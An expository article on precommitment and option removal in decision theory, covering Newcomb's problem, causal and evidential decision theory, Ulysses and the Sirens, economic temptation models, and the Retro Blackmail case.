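# Removing options from a future self: the "drop the second box" strategy in decision theory

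## Newcomb's problem and the idea of dropping a box

Dropping the second box is a strategy for Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory (the study of how an agent should choose given what it believes and wants). The agent faces two boxes. One visibly holds $1,000. A predictor will shortly put $1,000,000 in the other, but only if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind. The agent knows that it will take both boxes if both are in front of it, and that a good predictor will foresee this. So before the predictor acts, the agent throws the $1,000 away, and later it takes the one box that remains.

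Dropping the box seems odd, because people normally prefer more options to fewer, as Elster observes in *Ulysses Revisited*, and the agent could simply have planned to leave the $1,000 alone. It makes sense only if the agent distrusts its own plan and has reason to. "Drop the second box" is a convenient label, not a standard term. Philosophers and economists write of binding, precommitment and commitment devices, and use those words for several different things.

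### The problem

Robert Nozick first published the puzzle in 1969, in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces two boxes. The first is opaque, and the second is transparent and always holds $1,000. The agent may take the first box alone (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Before the agent chooses, a predictor with an excellent record has forecast the choice. If the predictor expected one-boxing, it put $1,000,000 in the first box. If it expected two-boxing, it left that box empty. The agent knows all of this except the forecast.

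| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-boxing | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Details of the problem vary by author. In Nozick's original, both boxes were opaque, as Schmidtz and Wright point out in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, but this doesn't change the structure of the problem. Some writers number the boxes the other way round.

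In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) assumes that the predictor is part of the physical world and cannot see the future directly. The agent cares only about the money, values each extra dollar equally and plays once, so it has no reputation to protect. It also has ample time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes. Neal calls this condition crucial because any earlier thinking might influence the forecast. An agent that drops the second box uses that earlier period, when its actions can still affect the forecast.

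### Two theories and two answers

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected effects. An act's expected utility is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and under CDT those weights reflect only what the act would bring about. By the time the agent chooses, the first box is either full or empty, and the choice cannot change that. If *p* is the agent's probability that the box is full, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × *p* and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × *p* + $1,000, which is $1,000 more whatever *p* is. The table shows the same result without probabilities, since the lower row pays $1,000 more in each column. One act dominates another if it does better in every possible state of the world, so this is called the dominance argument for taking both boxes.

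Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. It weights each outcome by its probability given the act, such as the probability that the first box is full given that the agent takes only that box. Suppose the predictor is right with probability *R*, whichever act the agent chooses. One-boxing is then worth $1,000,000 × *R*, and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × (1 − *R*) + $1,000. With *R* at 0.9, the figure that Schmidtz and Wright use, one-boxing is worth $900,000 and two-boxing is worth $101,000. The two values are equal at *R* = 0.5005, so EDT recommends one-boxing even if the predictor is only slightly better than chance.

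Many readers of *Scientific American* worked out that cutoff when the magazine ran the puzzle in 1973. Nozick reviewed their letters, and Gardner published his comments the next year in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*. A common complaint was that the dominance argument treats the contents of the box as independent of the choice, when the two are plainly correlated. Nozick answered with the example of a man who knows that his father is either S or T. S died young of a hereditary disease, and the gene for it also produces a leaning towards scholarship. The man would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but an academic career would be evidence that S is his father. Nozick thought everyone would find it wild to choose baseball for that reason, because no choice of career can change who one's father is. So correlation between act and state is not enough to defeat dominance; the act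 must influence the state. He cautioned, though, that one cannot settle a hard case merely by producing an easy one that resembles it.

The argument has gone on since. Of the first 148 letters, 89 favoured one-boxing and 37 two-boxing. Neal, who counts fifty-seven years without a consensus, argues for two-boxing if the predictor could be built with present technology, and for one-boxing if it works by simulating the agent's thoughts. Two-boxers also disagree about their reasons. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells defend taking both but reject the dominance principle on which the usual case rests.

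The case for dropping the second box doesn't depend on how this dispute is settled. The strategy is for an agent that would take both boxes if it could, and that considers the problem before the forecast is made. At that point, such an agent would want to commit to one-boxing, as *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) makes explicit. A follower of CDT can accept this, since an act that comes before the forecast can influence it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, a causal theorist may hold that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box but that one-boxing itself is irrational.

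### Removal as cutting a branch

Describing an early act that changes a later choice requires a decision tree, because the payoff table shows only a single choice at a single time. The tree starts from a root and splits wherever the agent has a choice, until every path ends in an outcome. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) defines this structure precisely. Each choice point, or node, has a decision problem consisting of the agent's beliefs at that point, its values and the acts available to it. Each available act has exactly one arrow leading from the node. The set of acts at a node is that later self's menu.

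With the chance to drop the second box added at the start, Newcomb's problem looks like this:

```
keep the second box --> predictor acts --> take the first box only


\-> take both boxes

drop the second box --> predictor acts --> take the first box only
```

The lower path is the upper one with a branch missing. Meacham describes partial binding as performing an act that leads to a pruned copy of the original tree, without the acts that conflict with the agent's plan. The earlier self needs some way to prune the tree, such as a deep lake to throw the box into, and the usual statement of Newcomb's problem doesn't include one. Dropping the box is therefore an extra option for the earlier self, and it leaves the later self with one option fewer than in the standard problem.

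In Newcomb's problem, dropping the second box can also affect what is in the first, whereas locking the biscuit tin and hiding the key leaves everything else in the kitchen as it was. The predictor acts after the agent drops the box and before the agent chooses, and it decides whether to fill the first box by what it expects the agent to take. If it knows that only the first box remains, it has every reason to expect the agent to take that box alone, and so to fill it.

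### Naive and sophisticated agents

Whether an agent sees any point in pruning its decision tree depends on how it interprets that tree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* sets out the usual example in full. Ulysses is sailing home past the Sirens, whose song makes sailors want to stay on their island for good. For now, he would most like to sail past untied and carry on to Ithaca. His second choice is to have the crew tie him to the mast, which is humiliating but gets him home, and his last choice is to stay on the island.

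A naive agent assumes that it will follow whatever plan it makes. Naive Ulysses thinks all three paths are open to him, so he picks the best one, sets off untied and never gets home. A sophisticated agent correctly predicts its later choices and uses that prediction to choose now. It plans backwards, first working out what it will want at the last node and then ruling out any path it would abandon there. Sophisticated Ulysses sees that he will not sail on once he has heard the song. He can therefore only be tied to the mast or end up on the island, so he chooses to be tied.

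A naive CDT agent at the root of the Newcomb tree keeps the second box and plans to one-box. When it comes time to choose, the first box is already full or empty, and taking the second adds $1,000 either way, so the agent takes both. The predictor has most likely foreseen this, and the agent leaves with $1,000. Some of the magazine's letter-writers hoped to do better with the same plan. They would try hard to decide on one box while the predictor was still gathering its data, and trust that they would change their minds at the last minute. Nozick commented that they underestimated the predictor. A sophisticated agent rules out "keep the second box, then leave it" because it knows it would not follow through, so dropping the box begins to look attractive.

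The comparison with Ulysses is imperfect because the Sirens' song changes what he wants, while the two-boxer wants money both before and after the forecast. Its conduct can affect the contents of the first box only before the forecast, so its earlier and later selves disagree about whether to take both boxes even though they want the same thing.

### Four things that people call commitment

Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), relay a thought experiment in which someone offers a CDT agent a "binding precommitment" to one-box, effective before the prediction. The description doesn't specify how the precommitment binds the agent. Throwing the second box in the lake would bind it, and a fine, a firm resolution or a rewired mind might too, but these methods leave the agent in quite different positions.

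*Removing an option* means changing the world outside the agent so that the agent can no longer perform a later act, which deletes a branch from the decision tree. The later self may still want the $1,000 but cannot take it. Ulysses's ropes also remove an option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) uses them as an example of depriving the later self of the power to thwart a plan, a more extreme strategy than giving it an incentive to cooperate.

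*Making an option costly* leaves the option available but lowers its payoff. Suppose the agent signs an enforceable contract to pay $2,000 if it takes the second box. Two-boxing now yields $999,000 if the first box is full and a loss of $1,000 if it is empty, while one-boxing yields $1,000,000 or nothing. One-boxing now dominates, so a causal decision theorist will leave the second box alone without changing its decision theory. Any fine above $1,000 has this effect. A retirement account with a penalty for early withdrawal works the same way, as does a promise to a friend if the saver hates breaking promises. However, the later self can still take the option, and may do so if the penalty turns out to be unenforceable or the temptation grows.

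*Resolving not to take an option* changes neither the branches nor the payoffs. The agent decides to one-box and relies on itself to follow through. The philosophers Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen have argued that adopting a plan can make it rational to carry the plan out, even if the agent prefers otherwise when the time comes. Critics reply that it is hard to make sense of an agent that chooses against its own all-things-considered preference. An agent that still reasons by CDT when it reaches the boxes will notice that keeping its resolution costs it $1,000.

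*Becoming a different chooser* also leaves the decision tree intact, but changes the agent who chooses at the later node. In an example of Derek Parfit's, a robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly irrational. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber's only sensible course is to leave. In Newcomb's problem, an agent could similarly rewrite its own decision procedure before the forecast so that it routinely takes only one box.

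"Internal binding" refers to either a resolution or a rewritten procedure. Both act on the agent's own mind and leave the unwanted act possible. "Binding" is the broader term for irrevocably fixing one's future course of action, whether by internal means or by removing options. A fine does not quite qualify, since the later self can still choose to pay it.

Other writers draw these distinctions differently. Meacham distinguishes binding as having extra acts available from binding as having extra willpower. Paglieri, in *Ulysses' will* (2012), counts using external constraints as self-control but not as willpower. The terms "precommitment" and "commitment device" commonly cover penalties as well as the removal of options. Ainslie (1992), in *Commitment Passage*, describes a class of "extrapsychic" devices, meaning physical or social arrangements that act on a person's future motivation. He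 includes both Ulysses's ropes and the physician Galen's advice to find a friend who will point out one's every error, although such a friend doesn't remove any options.

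## Why having fewer options can be better

An agent gains nothing from a smaller menu if it will choose later by the preferences it has now and nobody reacts to the menu. To prove this, let *u* measure how good each item is by the agent's present preferences, and let menu B contain every item on menu A and possibly more.

1. The agent will take the best item available, so a menu is worth the highest *u* on it.
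2. The best item on A is also on B, so B is worth at least as much as A.

Dean (2022), in *Preference for Commitment*, applies the same argument to adding one item at a time to a menu. The agent will take a new item if it is better than everything already on the menu and ignore it otherwise, so the agent either gains or loses nothing.

Economists study such cases in two stages. The agent first chooses a menu and later chooses an item from it, as someone might pick a restaurant in the morning and a dish at lunchtime. *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979) uses this set-up to model people who value larger menus because they don't yet know what they will want. Removing an option is better only if the gain outweighs the value of this flexibility.

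The proof fails if the later self will not choose by *u*, for example because a craving has changed its preferences. It can also fail for an agent whose wants never change but who evaluates the choice at a later time, as the two-boxer does once the predictor has acted. Finally, it fails if others respond to the menu, as the predictor does, because the same option may then be worth more on a short menu than on a long one. Economists have worked out the case of changed preferences in most detail, and their favourite example is Ulysses.

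### Ropes and wax

In Homer's *Odyssey* (trans. A. T. Murray, 1919), the goddess Circe warns Ulysses (Odysseus in Greek) that no one who hears the Sirens ever gets home. She tells him to stop his sailors' ears with wax. If he wants to listen, the men should bind him to the mast, and if he begs them to let him go, they should add more rope. He follows her advice. When the Sirens sing, he longs to hear more and signals with his brows for the crew to untie him, but two of them tie him tighter. Once the ship is out of earshot, the men take out the wax and release him.

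The ropes take away Ulysses' option of going to the island, while the wax only blocks the song's influence on the sailors. They could still turn the ship towards the island at any moment, but they have no wish to because they can't hear the song. The wax isn't quite internal binding either, since it keeps the sailors' minds as they are.

The ropes would be useless if the crew still obeyed Ulysses after tying him up, because he could order them to untie him. He has to take away his later self's authority as well as its freedom to move, so he tells the crew in advance to ignore what he asks for later.

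Ulysses can safely listen to the Sirens because the ropes stop him from joining them. Wax in his own ears would also have got him home, but he wouldn't have heard the song. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, describes a modern case with the same structure. At 1pm he would like to spend five minutes on social media, and he would rather spend none than thirty. He knows that at 1:05 he will want to stay for the full thirty, so if he plans with that in mind, he won't log on at all. But if at 12:59 he can install an app that will log him off after five minutes, he no longer has the option of staying on, so he can log on and have the five minutes he wants, less whatever the app costs him.

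### A later self with other preferences

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, opens with Ulysses's order to tighten the ropes, but his theory doesn't require an outside temptation like the Sirens. He considers a person who plans how much to consume over time and gives less weight to pleasures that are further off. Because a pleasure's weight changes as its date approaches, a plan that was best on Monday may no longer be best on Friday, even if nothing unexpected has happened.

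Suppose someone counts today's pleasures in full and all later ones at half. This person can have either a treat worth 10 on Friday or one worth 15 on Saturday. On Monday the treats count for 5 and 7.5, so the person plans to wait. On Friday they count for 10 and 7.5, so the person takes the smaller treat.

This reversal can't happen if each day of delay reduces a pleasure's weight by the same proportion. If each day takes off a fifth, the treats count for about 4.1 and 4.9 on Monday and for 10 and 12 on Friday, so waiting is better on both days. Strotz proves that, in his model, a person is sure to confirm earlier plans only if their discount rate is constant. He saw no reason to think people naturally discount like this, and supposed that most are born overvaluing what is near. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, psychology experiments suggest that he was right about this.

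Strotz describes two ways to deal with such reversals. Under "consistent planning", a person rejects any plan that a later self would abandon and picks the best of the rest, as a sophisticated agent does. Under "precommitment", the person makes sure that the later self will comply, by taking an irrevocable step or arranging a penalty. Strotz chose to receive his academic salary in twelve monthly payments instead of nine, although he lost interest by doing so. He gave joining the army as an example of an especially powerful device. He expected people to regret such steps later, at least for a while, since a person who would never want to back out has no need to precommit.

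Later economists restated his idea in terms of menus. Let *v* measure how strongly each item attracts the later self. That self takes whatever has the highest *v*, and the present self values the menu at the *u* of whatever that turns out to be. If two items tie on *v*, the later self takes the one with the higher *u*. By this rule, which Lipman and Pesendorfer (2011) set out in *Temptation*, a menu A is worth

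max *u*(x) over the items x in A for which *v*(x) ≥ *v*(y) for every y in A.

If *u* and *v* rank everything alike, this is the highest *u* on the menu, and a larger menu again cannot hurt. If they differ, a new item does harm when the later self would choose it and the present self prefers what the later self would have chosen without it. An item the later self would not choose makes no difference, so Strotz's agent would pay nothing to remove it.

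### Temptations that cost something even when resisted

People do sometimes avoid temptations that they expect to resist. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, account for this with a diner who prefers a vegetarian dish in the morning but knows that she will crave a hamburger by lunchtime. She may choose a vegetarian restaurant because she expects to give in, or because holding out would be unpleasant. In their model, a menu A is worth

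W(A) = max over x in A of [*u*(x) + *v*(x)] − max over y in A of *v*(y).

Here *u* is the value of an item when it is the only one on the menu, and *v* measures how tempting it is. The diner takes the item with the highest sum of *u* and *v*, a compromise between what she thinks best and what she craves. If that item is x, the menu is worth *u*(x) minus the gap between *v*(x) and the highest *v* on the menu. This gap is called the cost of self-control. It is zero if she takes the most tempting item or if the menu has only one item, so a one-item menu is worth exactly that item's *u*.

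The two-line proof fails here because it values a menu only by what the agent takes from it. In this model, a burger that the diner never orders can still make her lunch worse. Other theories give different reasons why an unchosen item might do harm. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026) mentions temptation and regret over a forgone alternative, and adds the prospect of having one's choice scrutinized in hindsight.

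Gul and Pesendorfer derive their formula from conditions on how a person ranks menus. The distinctive condition is *set betweenness*: if menu A is at least as good as menu B, then the combined menu is no better than A and no worse than B. A standard chooser satisfies this condition because she finds the combined menu exactly as good as A, but someone who faces temptation may find it worse than A.

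The condition follows from some assumptions about temptation. An item that the diner doesn't take can never make her better off, and only the most tempting item on the menu takes any effort to resist. Suppose she would take the salad from a menu of salad and burger, though the burger tempts her more. Having only the salad must be at least as good as having both, since she would eat the same thing with nothing to resist. Having only the burger can't be better than having both, because she could still order the burger from the combined menu without resisting anything.

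This leaves three possible patterns for someone who would rather be limited to salad than to a burger. If having both options is as good to her as having only salad, the burger doesn't tempt her. If having both is no better than having only the burger, she expects to give in. If having both is better than having only the burger but worse than having only salad, she expects to resist the burger but find it a strain.

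The diner's ranking of menus fits the formula exactly when it satisfies set betweenness and three more familiar conditions. The ranking must be complete and consistent, it must not jump when menus change slightly, and mixing two menus with the same third one must not change which of the two she prefers. If the ranking is allowed to jump in certain ways, the only other possibility is Strotz's rule. The formula reduces to his rule when temptation becomes too hard to resist.

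### What one would pay to remove the burger

Suppose the salad has a *u* of 10 and a *v* of 0, and the burger has a *u* of 4 and a *v* of 3. Under Strotz's rule, the later self compares 0 with 3 and eats the burger, so the menu with both is worth 4. Under Gul and Pesendorfer's rule, the diner compares 10 + 0 with 4 + 3 and eats the salad. Subtracting the highest *v*, 3, from the salad's total of 10 makes the menu worth 7.

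| Menu | Strotz | Gul and Pesendorfer |
|---|---|---|
| Salad only | 10, eats salad | 10, eats salad |
| Burger only | 4, eats burger | 4, eats burger |
| Salad and burger | 4, eats burger | 7, eats salad |

The diner would therefore pay up to 6 to remove the burger in Strotz's model and up to 3 in Gul and Pesendorfer's, measured in units of *u* and assuming that paying in the morning doesn't alter the craving at lunchtime. In Strotz's model she pays to change what she will eat, while in Gul and Pesendorfer's she would eat the salad anyway and pays to avoid the effort of resisting the burger. In that second case, someone who saw only her lunch orders couldn't tell that she had any reason to pay.

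The gap between the two prices depends on how tempting the burger is. Let *t* be the burger's *v*, and keep everything else fixed. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, the diner gets 10 − *t* if she resists and 4 if she gives in, so she would pay *t* to remove the burger, up to a limit of 6. If *t* is above 6, she gives in, and the price is 6 in both models. If *t* is 0.01, she would pay only 0.01, while Strotz's diner would still pay 6, because even the slightest temptation decides what the later self eats. That seems too much for so weak a craving, and Gul and Pesendorfer's model is more plausible for temptations that people can usually resist easily.

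Removing the burger can help in one model and hurt in the other. Suppose the restaurant also serves fries, with a *u* of 2 and a *v* of 2. Without the burger, the later self in Strotz's model would choose the fries, and the value of the menu would fall from 4 to 2, so that diner would pay to keep the burger. Gul and Pesendorfer's diner would eat salad in either case, but removing the burger would raise the value of her menu from 7 to 8 because fries are easier to resist. An agent who expects to give in has to consider what it would choose next, because removing only the most tempting item may leave it worse off.

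### Uncertain and misjudged temptations

Someone without self-control may also be willing to pay 3. Dean describes an agent who never resists temptation but is tempted only half the time. If Strotz's diner craves the burger on half of all days, she eats it on those days and salad on the rest. The menu is then worth 7 on average, the same as for the diner who always resists. Telling the two diners apart requires seeing what they eat as well as what they would pay.

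Set betweenness can also fail when people are uncertain about what will tempt them. In *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009) object that the condition excludes plausible kinds of temptation. Suppose a dieter wants to eat broccoli, with a *u* of 10, but will crave either chocolate or potato chips, each with a *u* of 4. The two cravings are equally likely, and the dieter will give in if the craved food is on the menu. A menu of broccoli and just one of the snacks gives an even chance of eating broccoli, so it is worth 7. With all three foods on the menu, the dieter is sure to give in, so it is worth only 4. The combined menu is therefore worse than either of the smaller ones, which set betweenness rules out.

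Gul and Pesendorfer anticipated some exceptions of this sort. Temptation might be random, they noted, or might build up as a menu gets longer, but they set both cases aside to stay close to the standard theory. The objection limits how widely their formula applies, but it doesn't weaken the case for smaller menus. Removing either snack from the full menu is worth 3 to the dieter, and removing both is worth 6.

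Misjudging one's own temptations is a more practical problem, since both models assume that the agent forecasts its later choices correctly. Someone who ignores temptation values a menu by its best item and never pays to shorten it. Someone who underestimates temptation may pay for a remedy that is too weak. In another of Dean's examples, salad has a *u* of 5 and a *v* of 0, and a burger has a *u* of 1 and a *v* of 9, but the diner believes the burger's *v* is only 5. She can sign a contract that fines her $2 for eating the burger, which lowers its *u* and *v* by 2 each.

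Without the contract, she expects to eat the burger, since 1 + 5 is more than 5, and end up with 1. With it, she expects the burger's total to drop to 2, so that she will eat the salad at a self-control cost of 3 and end up with 2. She therefore signs. At lunch, the burger's true total is −1 + 7 = 6, which still beats the salad's 5. She eats it, pays the fine and ends up with −1, worse off than if she had never signed. Taking the burger off the menu would have left her with 5 however strong the craving was. A fine has to be large enough to outweigh the temptation, so setting it requires a good estimate of how strong the temptation will be, while removing the option requires no such estimate.

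### Who gains when an option goes

These calculations all use *u*, the morning self's preferences, to value menus. If the lunchtime self really has different preferences, it loses the burger it wanted, and it isn't obvious why the morning self should prevail. Strotz regarded a person over time as "an infinity of individuals". He compared the problem to a family of brothers in which the eldest controls an estate's yearly income until he dies and the next one takes over. The eldest can set up an irrevocable trust to bind his successors, but that power doesn't make his wishes more important than theirs. On this view, as Gul and Pesendorfer point out, removing an option can never be a clear improvement, because the self that would have taken it is worse off.

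Their own model has only one set of preferences, which covers menus as well as meals. At lunchtime the diner still agrees that she would be better off if the burger weren't on the menu, so removing it is an unambiguous gain. But when temptation is overwhelming, she behaves exactly like Strotz's diner. Both would pay 6 to avoid the burger, and both would eat it if it were available. We therefore can't tell from a diner's choices whether she is one person avoiding a burden or an earlier self overruling a later one.

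Pettigrew raises a related worry about autonomy. Many philosophers hold that removing a person's options reduces their autonomy, particularly if they would have chosen those options. If each temporary self has its own claim to autonomy, the app that ends a session after five minutes infringes the claim of the self that wants to stay online. But if the claim belongs to the whole person, using the app may be a way for that person to direct their own life. Pettigrew leaves the question open. The case for assigning the claim to the whole person is stronger when the change of preference is brief and later regretted, as with half an hour lost to social media, and weaker when the change would last. For example, if someone expects to want children in ten years but makes that impossible now because the idea is unappealing today, it is not clear that they are protecting anyone from temptation.

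## Dropping the second box before and after the prediction

The second box harms a two-boxer in Newcomb's problem only because the predictor is less likely to fill the first box for an agent that will take both, not because the agent has a craving to guard against. Dropping the second box is therefore worth $1,000,000 times the increase in the agent's chance of finding the first box full, minus the $1,000 given up. For a CDT agent, this can be almost $1,000,000 before the prediction, but it is a loss of $1,000 afterwards.

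### What the removal is worth

Let *M* be $1,000,000, let *K* be $1,000, and let *R*, as before, be the probability that the predictor is right. A CDT agent considers the problem before the prediction and knows that it will take both boxes if it can. If it keeps the second box, it is sure of *K* and gets *M* only if the predictor makes a mistake. Keeping the box is therefore worth

*K* + (1 − *R*)*M*.

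If the agent drops the second box, the predictor should expect it to take the first box alone. Suppose the predictor is exactly as accurate about this agent as about anyone else. The first box is then full with probability *R*, and dropping the second is worth *RM*. The gain from dropping it is

*RM* − *K* − (1 − *R*)*M* = (2*R* − 1)*M* − *K*.

| Predictor's accuracy | Keep the second box | Drop it | Gain from dropping it |
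|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $501,000 | $500,000 | −$1,000 |
| 0.5005 | $500,500 | $500,500 | $0 |
| 0.6 | $401,000 | $600,000 | $199,000 |
| 0.75 | $251,000 | $750,000 | $499,000 |
| 0.9 | $101,000 | $900,000 | $799,000 |
| 0.99 | $11,000 | $990,000 | $979,000 |

At an accuracy of 0.99, the agent would pay up to $979,000 to drop the second box before the prediction. At that price, it would come out $21,000 ahead ninety-nine times in a hundred, and once in a hundred it would find the first box empty and lose $979,000. It accepts these odds only because it values each extra dollar equally, and most people would stop at a much lower price.

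The gain is zero when *R* = ½ + *K*/2*M*, which is 0.5005. EDT starts to recommend one-boxing at the same accuracy because the calculation is the same. The CDT agent, however, drops the box because doing so will influence the predictor, so it doesn't have to treat its choice as evidence. Schwarz's *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* and Yudkowsky's *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* both treat the case for committing this early as uncontroversial.

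The strategy is worthwhile even with a mediocre predictor. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60% of the time, though Neal suspects that many people would still take one. A two-boxer who agrees with Nozick should still pay up to $199,000 to drop the second box before the prediction.

### What the predictor has to notice

These figures depend on the assumption that the predictor registers the removal and counts an agent with one box left as a one-boxer.

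A predictor can be fairly accurate without watching the agent. Neal thinks someone could build one today that sorts people into categories and checks how often the members of each category have one-boxed. He imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, where the predictor might use church membership lists, library loans or bowling scores and be right 80% of the time. Throwing the second box into a lake doesn't change any of these records. If the agent belongs to a category of two-boxers, this predictor will leave the first box empty as often as before, and the agent will have lost $1,000.

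The agent doesn't need to be confident that the predictor will notice the removal. If the predictor notices it with probability *s*, and otherwise treats the agent as a two-boxer, dropping the box raises the expected payoff by *s*(2*R* − 1)*M* − *K*. At an accuracy of 0.99, this is positive if *s* is above roughly 0.1%.

A predictor that does see the box sink could hardly be wrong. If it is then certain to fill the first box, an agent who drops the second is sure to receive *M*, and the gain from dropping it becomes *RM* − *K*. At an accuracy of 0.99, this raises the gain from $979,000 to $989,000. The change is much larger if the predictor does no better than chance with people who have both boxes, because dropping the second box then gains $499,000, whereas the earlier formula gives a loss of $1,000. The break-even accuracy of 0.5005 therefore applies only if the predictor is equally accurate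 for agents with one box and agents with two.

The second assumption is about how the predictor decides whether to fill the box. On Yudkowsky's account, the predictor rewards people for taking only the first box, however they come to take it, so an agent who has already dropped the second box would seem to qualify. But a predictor could instead reward only people who would leave the $1,000 behind if it were there. By that standard, someone who dropped the second box because they distrusted their own later choice is a two-boxer. They would lose the $1,000 and get the million only if the predictor made a mistake.

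A predictor could also refuse to pay anyone who tampers with the boxes. Nozick's original paper has a similar rule, under which the predictor leaves the first box empty for anyone who chooses at random. Neal considers this restriction unmotivated and compares it to withholding the million from people whose reasoning involves logarithms. If the predictor did the same to agents that drop the second box, such an agent would get nothing, when it could have expected $11,000 by keeping both. The usual statement of the problem doesn't cover this case, so an agent would need to know the rule before dropping the box.

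### Moving the removal along the timeline

Suppose the predictor examines the agent at nine o'clock, fills the first box or leaves it empty at ten, and lets the agent choose at noon. At eight, a CDT agent would pay a large sum to drop the second box. At eleven, it would instead pay up to $1,000 to keep it, because the first box is already full or empty and, by the dominance argument, dropping the second loses exactly $1,000. At noon, throwing the second box away and taking the first amounts to one-boxing, which the CDT agent rejects for the same reason.

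Dropping the second box at half past nine is a less obvious case, because the first box is still empty but the examination is over. It still works if the predictor will check on the agent again before ten, but otherwise it is too late. The deadline for a CDT agent is therefore when the predictor gathers its last piece of evidence, which may be long before it touches the boxes.

Meacham describes a predictor that makes its forecast before the agent is even born, so nothing the agent does can influence it. A CDT agent cannot drop the second box in time, and it gets $1,000 however good it is at binding itself. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* gives a similar example, in which the predictor reads the agent's genes. According to CDT, committing to one-boxing is pointless at any time after birth, so the agent would have to imagine choosing its own genes.

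The time between the prediction and the choice also matters, so Neal requires plenty of it. Suppose a CDT agent did all its thinking before nine and could not reconsider. Settling on one box could cause the predictor to expect one-boxing, so CDT could recommend it, and the agent would not need to drop the second box. Neal is dismissive of versions of the problem that allow less time, such as one that gives the agent a minute to choose and another that relies on brain signals that appear 350 to 400 milliseconds before a person is aware of deciding.

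Given a whole morning, a CDT agent will go over the question again and decide to take both boxes. Some philosophers think this later reasoning only reveals a choice that was already latent in the agent. Neal replies that people can reconsider and reach a quite different conclusion. If he is right, deciding early to one-box does little to stop a CDT agent from later taking both boxes, but dropping the second box in the lake early leaves it nothing to reconsider.

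All this assumes that the agent hears about the game before the prediction. In what Schwarz treats as the standard version, it hears only afterwards. It might still prepare by becoming an agent that always one-boxes in such games, but Schwarz objects that this could just as easily backfire. In a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge, a demon puts the million in the opaque box only for people who would take both boxes in the original problem. Everyone takes both boxes in the demon's game, so committed one-boxers leave with $1,000 and two-boxers with $1,001,000. He sees no reason to think this game less likely than Newcomb's. An agent that dropped the second box in one particular game would be safe from the demon, because it would still be disposed to two-box elsewhere, but it would have to know about that particular game in advance.

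### Retro Blackmail

A CDT agent can turn down protection that it badly needs because the offer comes slightly too late. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) shows this with an artificial agent that has grown rich on the stock market. An honest researcher who is good at predicting such systems can release a computer virus that will cost the researcher and the agent $150 million each. Only a payment of $100 million from the agent will stop it. The researcher will release the virus only if confident that the agent will pay.

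Once the virus is out, a CDT agent pays, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher can foresee this and so releases the virus. If the agent knew that the researcher was about to steal its source code, it would pay for a way to commit itself to refusing. The researcher would then see from the code that the agent never pays, and would not release the virus.

In Retro Blackmail, the researcher already has the agent's original code. The agent then gets a chance to alter itself so that it will refuse all such demands, and the researcher decides afterward whether to release the virus. The researcher knows about this chance and predicts from the original code whether the agent will take it. The alteration looks clearly worthwhile, since an agent that would make it will never face the demand.

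A CDT agent doesn't see it this way. The researcher is studying a copy of its earlier self, and nothing that the agent does now can influence how that copy behaves. The agent's losses, in millions of dollars, look like this:

| | Researcher expects refusal | Researcher expects payment |
|---|---|---|
| Agent commits itself to refusing | 0 | 150 |
| Agent makes no commitment | 0 | 100 |

Committing makes no difference in the first column and costs the agent $50 million in the second, so it declines. The researcher foresees this too and collects $100 million. According to Soares and Fallenstein, an agent that was sure the researcher expected payment would even spend $49 million to avoid the alteration, because losing $149 million in total is better than losing $150 million.

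Here the agent protects itself by modifying its own mind, but permanently locking its money away would work no better if the researcher relied only on the old code. If the researcher also checked the agent's bank account before releasing the virus, locking up the money would influence the researcher's decision, and a CDT agent would do it.

Soares and Fallenstein think the agent should reason that its copy will consider the same alteration and come to the same conclusion, so an agent that accepts the alteration can expect the researcher to have foreseen this. A standard CDT agent can't take this into account, because the link between it and its copy isn't causal. The same limit would apply to any decision procedure that a CDT agent wrote for itself. *Son of CDT*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, describes a successor program that one-boxes if the predictor examines the successor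 itself. Soares and Fallenstein expect such a program to keep doing badly in problems that began before it was created.

### When the agent can see the million

An EDT agent facing the usual opaque box will take only the first box whether or not the second is there. It expects *RM* either way, so it wouldn't pay anything to drop the second.

The situation changes if both boxes are transparent. In Arbital's *Transparent Newcomb's Problem*, the predictor fills the first box if and only if it expects the agent to take only that box if the agent sees it full. The rule has to specify what the agent sees because an agent might take both boxes when the first is full and only the first when it is empty, which would make any unconditional prediction wrong.

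Once an EDT agent has looked, one-boxing can't give it evidence about the contents of the first box, because it already knows them. Taking the second box adds $1,000, so it takes both. The predictor foresees this and leaves the first box empty, so the agent nearly always gets $1,000, as a CDT agent would. Defenders of EDT ask two-boxers "why ain'cha rich?", but here the same objection applies to EDT.

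Before it looks, the agent can predict this. Meacham points out that an EDT agent that could bind itself at that stage would commit to one-boxing, and that the predictor would foresee this and fill the first box. Dropping the second box has the same effect if the predictor counts an agent with one box as a one-boxer. At an accuracy of 0.99, the agent expects $11,000 from keeping the second box and $990,000 from dropping it, the same amounts the CDT agent expected before the prediction.

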